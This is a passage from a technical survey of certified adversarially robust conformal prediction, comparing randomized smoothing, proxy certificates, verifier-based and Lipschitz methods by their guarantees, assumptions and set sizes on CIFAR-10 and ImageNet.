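Single-copy calibration can be much more conservative than calibration that uses each image's own miss rate. Suppose r/σ = 1, and at some threshold 95% of images miss their true label on 0.1% of noisy copies while the other 5% miss it on half. An attack can raise these rates to about 1.8% and 84%, which average 6%, so the threshold is safe for a 90% coverage target. Single-copy calibration uses only the average miss rate of 2.6% and has to allow for an attack raising it to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.026) + 1), or 17%. It would therefore reject the same threshold and return larger sets.

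The rule also needs fewer calibration images. For a 90% target, the extra 1 in the numerator requires about ten at any radius, whereas RCP1 needs 88 at r/σ = 1 and 1,937 at r/σ = 2. Both advantages grow with r/σ, which is consistent with the claim in *Front-Loaded Robust Conformal Prediction* that its sets are considerably smaller at larger radii for the same computation at test time.

The program has to estimate each mᵢ, which reintroduces estimation error. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore replace each mᵢ with a Clopper–Pearson upper bound that has failure probability δ/n, and lower the permitted risk to α − δ. A program that searches for the best threshold and then computes its bounds from the same noisy copies may also pick a threshold that looks good by chance. To avoid this, their calibration uses one batch of noise to choose a candidate threshold, then draws fresh noise and checks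 the rule at that candidate only. If the check fails, the method falls back on its most cautious setting. Both steps can use the same calibration images, since only reusing the noise would bias the check.

RCP1's other drawback is that its prediction sets vary from run to run. Using a few noisy copies of the input at test time instead of one reduces this variation. *Front-Loaded Robust Conformal Prediction* includes a variant that does this, producing nearly the same sets on every run and keeping the robustness guarantee.

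### Cheaper certificates for single predictions

In the November 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the single-copy idea to certificates for a classifier's top label, like the one from Cohen and colleagues. At test time, they replace the full certificate with a proxy certificate, a low-compute test that accepts or rejects a prediction, and limit how often the proxy makes a harmful mistake.

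The proxy in their experiments approves a label if the network's confidence in it, on one noisy copy of the input, is above a threshold t. Calibration needs unlabelled images only:

1. Run the full certificate on each calibration image.
2. Add noise once to the image and record the network's confidence in its predicted label.
3. Count a loss of 1 if the full certificate rejects the image but the proxy approves it, and 0 otherwise.
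4. Choose the smallest t for which conformal risk control holds the average loss at Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ) or less.

The resulting guarantee bounds the probability of a false approval, where the attack has changed the predicted label and the proxy approves it anyway. This probability is at most α for any attack within the radius that is chosen before the test noise is drawn. The guarantee is marginal, averaged over calibration sets, clean inputs and noise.

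The proof depends on the clean image, which the defender never sees. If the full certificate would approve the clean image, no attack within r can change its label. A false approval is therefore possible only for clean images that the full certificate would reject. The attacker can't change which images those are and can only raise the chance that the proxy approves, and the smoothing bound limits that increase. The bound is concave this time because it is an upper bound, and Jensen's inequality again extends it from single images to the average.

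There are two small gaps between the proof and the experiments. First, the full certificate is based on samples, which could raise the false-approval rate from 5% to 5.1% at the settings used. Second, the label returned at test time comes from a vote among 50 noisy copies. When two classes are nearly tied, this vote can differ from the exact majority, which is what the full certificate covers, and the proof doesn't account for the difference.

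On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, σ = 0.5, r = 0.14 and α = 5%, the full certificate approved 70.1% of images and the proxy 56.1%, with a false-approval rate of 2.3%. The proxy needs one pass and finding the label takes 50 more, for a total of 51 passes instead of 2,000. A user can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. This fallback took 829 passes on average and approved 72.4% of images, more than the full certificate alone because it includes the proxy's false approvals. It saves fewer passes as the proxy rejects more images: the full certificate alone takes 3.8 times as many passes as the fallback at r = 0, but only 1.3 times as many at r = 0.5.

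The next table shows the share of ImageNet images approved with the diffusion and transformer pipeline, again at σ = 0.5 and α = 5%. False-approval rates are in brackets. The full certificate used 10,000 copies per image, and heavy calibration used 20,000 copies of each calibration image.

| Radius r | Full certificate | Proxy, one-copy calibration | Proxy, heavy calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79.0% | 58.6% (1.8%) | 63.6% (2.6%) |
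| 0.38 | 73.4% | 47.6% (0.9%) | 56.0% (1.7%) |
| 0.50 | 68.4% | 37.5% (0.3%) | 49.8% (1.0%) |
| 0.75 | 59.8% | none | 38.9% (0.5%) |

Heavy calibration helps more as the radius grows. Below r = 0.2 it made little difference, and one-copy calibration approved slightly more images at r = 0.06 and r = 0.12. At r = 0.75, heavy calibration worked with 5,000 copies per image but failed with 2,500, because the average loss could not be brought under the 5% limit. With 400 calibration images, a proxy that approves none of 2,500 copies still has an upper bound of 0.5% on its approval rate, which the certificate raises to 14%. The full certificate rejects about 40% of images at this radius, so the average loss is nearly 6% even for a proxy that never approves anything.

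Like RCP1, one-copy calibration requires a minimum number of calibration images, which is 62 at r = 0.25 and 244 at r = 0.50. On CIFAR-10, the share of approved images stopped growing at about 500 calibration images. The method approved 28% of CIFAR-10 images under attack at r = 0.25, with a false-approval rate of 0.3%. The measured false-approval rates are mostly far below the 5% limit, in part because calibration treats every image that the full certificate rejects as one whose label an attack would change. The rate for a single calibration set can still exceed the limit, and it reached 5.8% in one run at r = 0.

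The 5% limit applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs, so their share among approved inputs can be higher. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, the proxy approved 47% of images, and the full certificate would have rejected 6% of those. For approved images of cats and deer, it would have rejected 12%. Approvals with confidence just above the threshold were also much less reliable than those with confidence near the top of the range. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where such errors are tolerable, for example to audit large data sets or to decide which inputs should get the full certificate.

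The method's variant that requires the least computation does not need a full certificate, even for calibration. It uses the same noisy copy to predict the label and decide whether to accept it, so each query needs only a single pass. The guarantee then covers a randomized prediction, limiting how often the proxy accepts a label from the noisy copy that differs from the label of the clean, noise-free image. *RRISE* (2026) trains a surrogate model to estimate the probabilities under noise and uses conformal calibration to turn the estimates into conservative certified radii.

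The proxy also works on text. In a test on a language model that sorts news articles into four topics, the noise deleted words at random and the attacker could insert up to r word fragments. The full certificate approved 89% of articles at r = 1 and 78% at r = 2, while the proxy approved 71% and 45%. The false-approval rate stayed between 3.3% and 4.5% for one to five insertions.

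## What the certificate covers, and how it compares with methods that do not smooth

RSCP, RSCP+, CAS, BinCP and RCP1 all aim for robust coverage of at least 1 − α. They differ in what the coverage probability averages over, how many noisy copies they need, and which scores and attacks they can handle. In the table, "data" means the random draw of the calibration set and the clean test input.

| | Probability taken over | Confidence bounds in the budget | Noisy copies required | Base score | Attacks |
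|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP | data | none | infinitely many | between 0 and 1 | ℓ2 |
| RSCP+ | data and noise | two | any number | between 0 and 1 | ℓ2 |
| CAS | data and noise | one per calibration point and label | any number | between 0 and 1 | ℓ2, added or deleted words, poisoned calibration data |
| BinCP | data and noise | one per calibration point and label | any number | any | ℓ2, ℓ1, added or deleted words |
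| BinCP, exact ℓ1 version | data | none | none (exact count) | any | ℓ1 |
| RCP1 | data and noise | none | one | any | any with a binary certificate |

An ℓ2 guarantee also covers some attacks measured in other norms. The ℓ1 norm of a change is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm, so a guarantee for ℓ2 radius r also covers every ℓ1 attack of size up to r. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. An attack that changes each of d colour values by at most ε has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√d, so the guarantee covers all such attacks when ε√d ≤ r.

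This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Jeary and colleagues describe the earlier smoothing methods as limited to ℓ2 attacks, while Massena and colleagues credit them with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ as well. The ℓ∞ guarantee exists but is weak, because the factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the usual 224 by 224 ImageNet image. Research on attacks often lets each colour value change by up to 8 brightness levels, and covering that on CIFAR-10 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. No smoothing method described here has given small prediction sets at such a radius.

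### What the defender has to assume

All five methods need a radius r before they can build a prediction set. Changing r later takes little computation, because the noisy scores stay the same and only the threshold or the bounds change. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker moves the input by more than r, and the defender, who sees only the perturbed input, can't tell how far it was moved.

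RCP1 still provides a floor in that case. If the user builds the sets for radius r and the attacker moves the input by a larger distance r′, coverage is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − (r′ − r)/σ ).

With σ = 0.5 and 90% sets built for r = 0.25, an attack of length 0.5 leaves coverage of at least 78%. RSCP and BinCP have no such lower bound that holds for all data. If nearly all true labels passed the clean test only narrowly, an attack slightly larger than r could in principle remove them all from the prediction sets.

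The calibration data must be clean. With 1,000 calibration scores and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. An attacker who can replace 20 of the scores can lower the threshold to the original 881st, which reduces coverage to 88%. Slightly altering every calibration image could reduce coverage further. CAS has a separate defence against such poisoning, which Zargarbashi and colleagues extend to altered labels as well as altered inputs.

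The clean version of the test input also has to be exchangeable with the calibration data. Zargarbashi and colleagues stress in their November 2026 paper that this applies only to the clean version, since the attacked one won't be exchangeable. The guarantee therefore covers attackers who alter inputs but not those who select them. Someone who submits only those of their own photographs whose prediction sets omit the true label needs no perturbation, and no radius protects against this. A new camera or a change of season can also break exchangeability. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski list the lack of a connection between robustness to perturbed inputs and robustness to such shifts as a limitation of BinCP.

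Even when these conditions hold, coverage is still only an average over inputs, and the failures may all fall on one group of users.

### Why the noise has to come last

The guarantees for RSCP+, CAS, sampled BinCP and RCP1 hold only if the attacker chooses x̃ before the defender draws the noise for that query.

A constructed example shows why more copies don't remove this condition. Suppose the defender uses the same N noise vectors v₁, …, v_N for every query, and the attacker knows them. Take a base score that gives the true label the best possible value everywhere except at the N points x̃ + v₁, …, x̃ + v_N, where it gives the worst. Fresh noise would land on one of these points with probability zero, so the exact average is still the best possible and the smoothing bound is not violated. But the defender's estimate uses exactly these N points, so it takes the worst possible value.

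A real network is less irregular than this, and fooling it on 150 known noisy copies at once is presumably harder than fooling it on one. But the proofs don't cover this case. Programmers often fix the random seed to make results reproducible, but the guarantee would no longer hold if an attacker learned the seed. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that with fresh noise for each query, the defender doesn't have to keep any seed secret permanently.

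If the base score is deterministic, this condition is unnecessary for RSCP with exact averages, the exact ℓ1 version of BinCP, and the methods below that bound the score without noise.

### How small the radii are

Most of the experiments on images use radii between 0.06 and 0.75, and the comparisons with other methods use radii of 0.02 or 0.03. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. The next table shows how much an attacker can change each value, in brightness levels out of 255, if they spread the change evenly over a given number of values.

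| Values changed | r = 0.02 | r = 0.125 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 levels | 32 levels | 64 levels |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3,072 (a whole CIFAR-10 image) | 0.09 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 150,528 (a whole ImageNet image) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

These radii cover only small changes. Making a whole CIFAR-10 image one level brighter is an invisible change with an ℓ2 length of 0.22, which r = 0.25 covers but r = 0.125 does not. The same change on ImageNet has a length of 1.52. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a length of 1.73, and a sticker on a road sign would be far outside every radius in the table.

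If the attacker has to submit an ordinary image file, each value can change only by whole levels. The attacker can then change at most 26 of the 3,072 values by one level at a radius of 0.02, and at most 1,016 at a radius of 0.125.

Small radii still matter, because an attacker chooses the most damaging direction. An attack of length 0.125 cut the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction on CIFAR-10 from 90% to below 30%. The certificate removes that weakness, but it covers only some of the changes that a person wouldn't notice.

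### Bounding the score without noise

Two other methods use the network itself, rather than noise, to limit how far an attack can raise the true label's score.

Verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP), by Jeary and colleagues, uses a neural network verifier, a program that takes the ball of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network could produce. This gives a lower and an upper bound on each label's probability. Like CAS, VRCP can apply its bounds either to each test input (VRCP–I) or to the calibration images (VRCP–C). With VRCP–C, a test input needs only one normal pass through the network.

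VRCP requires access to the network's weights, and the network has to be small, because exact verification takes too long on large networks and faster approximate verification gives bounds too loose to be useful. But the guarantee covers the whole perturbation ball at once, in any norm the verifier supports, and repeated queries give the same prediction set.

VRCP also works for regression. Jeary and colleagues tested it on predicting the total reward in simulated games between several agents. In one game, with each input value changed by up to 0.04, the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell to 74.5%. VRCP–C kept coverage at 96.6%, but its intervals were about 64% longer.

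The second method, lip-rcp, by Massena and colleagues, uses a network trained to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so each output changes by no more than the ℓ2 size of the attack. The score of label y is

S(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid( (f(x, y) − b)/T ),

where f(x, y) is the network's raw output for the label, and b and T are constants. The steepest slope of the sigmoid is 1/4, so an attack of size r can raise the score by at most r/(4T). With T = 0.1 and r = 0.02, for instance, the threshold rises by 0.05.

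RSCP relies on the same kind of limit, since an average over noise with σ = 0.16 also changes by at most about 2.5 per unit of distance. Smoothing imposes that limit on any network but requires running it on noisy inputs, while lip-rcp builds the limit into the weights during training. A lip-rcp prediction therefore takes no more computation than an ordinary one, and its guarantee, like VRCP's, involves no sampling. However, lip-rcp needs a specially trained network, and its protection is designed for ℓ2 only. Massena and colleagues also exclude attention-based networks, such as standard transformers, from those that have a finite Lipschitz constant.

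### Set sizes at small radii

On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.02, Jeary and colleagues found that VRCP's set sizes were distributed much like those of ordinary conformal prediction, while RSCP+ returned every label. At r = 0.03, VRCP–I averaged 4.45 labels, about half as many as RSCP+ with PTT. The advantage over PTT was smaller on datasets with more labels. On CIFAR-100 at r = 0.02, VRCP–I averaged 22.5 labels and RSCP+ with PTT averaged 26.4, a difference well within the uncertainty of the PTT figure.

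This test was hard for smoothing because the classifiers had not been trained on noisy images and because Jeary and colleagues set σ to twice the radius r, which keeps r/σ at 0.5 however small the attack is. RSCP+ therefore made the same allowance for an attack of 0.03 as it would have for one of 0.125 at σ = 0.25. With a classifier trained for σ = 0.25, r/σ would have been only 0.12 for the same attack of 0.03.

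Zargarbashi and Bojchevski replied that BinCP's sets are half as large as the verifier's at r = 0.02. The table they cite gives the verifier's CIFAR-10 set sizes at r = 0.03, so the radii may not match exactly. The conclusion still holds, since BinCP's sets are less than half the size of the verifier's even at r = 0.06.

The next table compares the published averages for a 90% target. A set built for a larger radius is also valid for a smaller one, so the comparison puts BinCP and RCP1, which use larger radii, at a disadvantage.

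| Data set | Method | Radius r | Noisy copies per test image | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RSCP+ with PTT | 0.03 | 1,024 | 8.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | VRCP–I | 0.03 | none | 4.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | VRCP–C | 0.03 | none | 5.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | BinCP | 0.06 | 2,000 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 0.06 | 1 | 2.16 |
| ImageNet | CAS | 0.02 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | lip-rcp | 0.02 | none | 111 |
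| ImageNet | RCP1 | 0.06 | 1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | 0.50 | 1 | 98.5 |

The table can't isolate the effect of the method because BinCP and RCP1 used larger, noise-trained ResNets. But a weak classifier doesn't explain VRCP's large CIFAR-10 sets. With the same network, ordinary conformal prediction gave sets averaging 1.72 labels under attack and still covered the true label 87.8% of the time. VRCP–I more than doubled the set size and raised coverage to 98.6%, far above the target. Most of the increase in set size probably comes from loose verifier bounds rather than the network's actual vulnerability to inputs within the ball.

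VRCP can also be slower than smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the verifier took about 0.5 seconds per image, while processing 1,024 noisy copies took 0.09 seconds. On CIFAR-100, the verifier took 7.2 seconds. VRCP–C runs the verifier only during calibration. On TinyImageNet, with a faster and looser verifier, the times were about equal.

VRCP's support for other norms has limited benefit at the attack sizes tested. Jeary and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images against ℓ∞ attacks of 0.001 and got average sets of 2.26 labels with VRCP–I. Such attacks have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.055, so the BinCP and RCP1 sets for r = 0.06 also cover them, and those sets are slightly smaller. A change of 0.001 is also only a quarter of a brightness level, so an attacker limited to ordinary image files couldn't make it. On larger images, or against larger ℓ∞ attacks, the factor of √d between the two norms would put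 smoothing at a large disadvantage.

In 2025, lip-rcp looked like the clear winner on ImageNet. It averaged 111 labels per prediction set and took 0.012 seconds per image, while CAS took 7.9 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels. Massena and colleagues couldn't run VRCP on ImageNet. They gave CAS only about 200 calibration images because it needs so much compute, but the small calibration set doesn't explain the difference, since lip-rcp still averaged 118.5 labels with equally few.

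But CAS was a weak baseline on this data set. At a 90% target, its corrected ImageNet sets were trivial in other experiments too, even with 2,000 copies. RCP1 later gave sets an eighth the size of lip-rcp's at three times the radius, also with a single pass through the network. Even at r = 0.50, 25 times the radius in the lip-rcp test, RCP1's average set size was slightly smaller than lip-rcp's. RCP1's guarantee is weaker because its sets are random, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

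On CIFAR-10, it is less clear whether lip-rcp or smoothing gives smaller sets. Massena and colleagues reported smaller sets for lip-rcp than for VRCP, CAS, and RSCP+ with PTT. Zargarbashi and colleagues then reported smaller sets for RCP1 than the published results for both VRCP and lip-rcp, at 90% and 95% coverage targets. They used their diffusion and transformer pipeline, whose transformer is 97.9% accurate, so the better classifier may account for much of the gain. The freedom to use such a model is arguably an advantage of smoothing, but it doesn't help a developer who has to run a small network on cheap hardware. A comparison on networks of similar size would be more useful to that developer.

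In a newer comparison of single predictions, from November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues report that randomized smoothing with 2,000 copies both certified and correctly classified 56% of ImageNet images at r = 0.14. A 2023 verification method by Hu and colleagues, which needs only one pass, did so for 35%. The networks again differed, but smoothing also did better in the results for prediction sets.

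### Defending against a list of attacks

Both verification and smoothing protect against every perturbation in the ball, including ones that no known attack would find. In *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is excessive, because verification effort goes toward attacks that are practically impossible and some of the resulting security claims can't be tested.

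Their method assumes that the defender knows the set of possible attacks and recalibrates the threshold for them. In the simplest version, the defender would run every listed attack on each calibration image and record the true label's highest score. These worst scores are exchangeable with the worst score of the test image, so the rank argument gives 90% coverage against any attack on the list, even if the attacker picks a different one for each image. The defender needs neither noise nor a verifier at test time, and the threshold rises only enough to cover the listed attacks.

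The guarantee covers only the attacks on the list. Carlevaro and colleagues propose adding new attacks as people discover them, which restores coverage only after each discovery. An attacker who knows the defence can also design an attack around it, and stronger or adaptive attacks have broken many earlier defences that resisted only known ones. A list may suit a certification body that tests products against specified threats, but it isn't enough against the attacker assumed in the rest of this literature, who knows the whole model.

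Carlevaro and colleagues report that experiments on real-world data sets support their method's efficiency. They also criticize randomized methods for producing overly conservative sets in order to give a formal guarantee. That was true of RSCP+ without PTT, but BinCP and RCP1 have since produced small sets with a guarantee on CIFAR-10.

Another alternative is to compute the score only from information that the attack leaves unchanged. The score is then the same before and after the attack, so ordinary calibration gives the full guarantee. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies this approach to detecting break-ins on computer networks, where an attacker controls some features of the traffic but not others.

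A score that never changes within distance r can't work against ℓ2 attacks on images. Any two images are connected by a chain of steps, each shorter than r, so the score would have to be the same for all images. The defender needs a setting in which the attacker can't change some of the useful information.

### Coverage for average perturbations

Ghosh and colleagues introduced probabilistically robust coverage in 2023. It requires the prediction set to contain the true label with probability 1 − α on average over random perturbations in the ball, which is a weaker guarantee than coverage under the worst perturbation. As Zargarbashi and Bojchevski describe the method, it first takes a quantile of each calibration image's scores over random perturbations and then a quantile over the images. BinCP has the same two-step structure but adds a certificate for the worst case.

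The difference between the average case and the worst case is very large for images. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 0.25 typically moves the image by only about 0.0045 in any given direction, including the one an attacker would choose. If 1% of the perturbations in the ball remove the true label, the average hardly changes, but an attacker who can find that 1% succeeds every time.

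Probabilistically robust coverage therefore suits sensor noise and other non-adversarial disturbances. It needs an assumption about how the perturbations are distributed, and without one, Massena and colleagues don't count it as a certificate against an attacker. They left it out of their benchmark for that reason. Comparing its set sizes with those of BinCP or RCP1 would also mean little, since we would expect a weaker guarantee to give smaller sets. Massena and colleagues say it complements the worst-case methods and can be applied on top of most of them.
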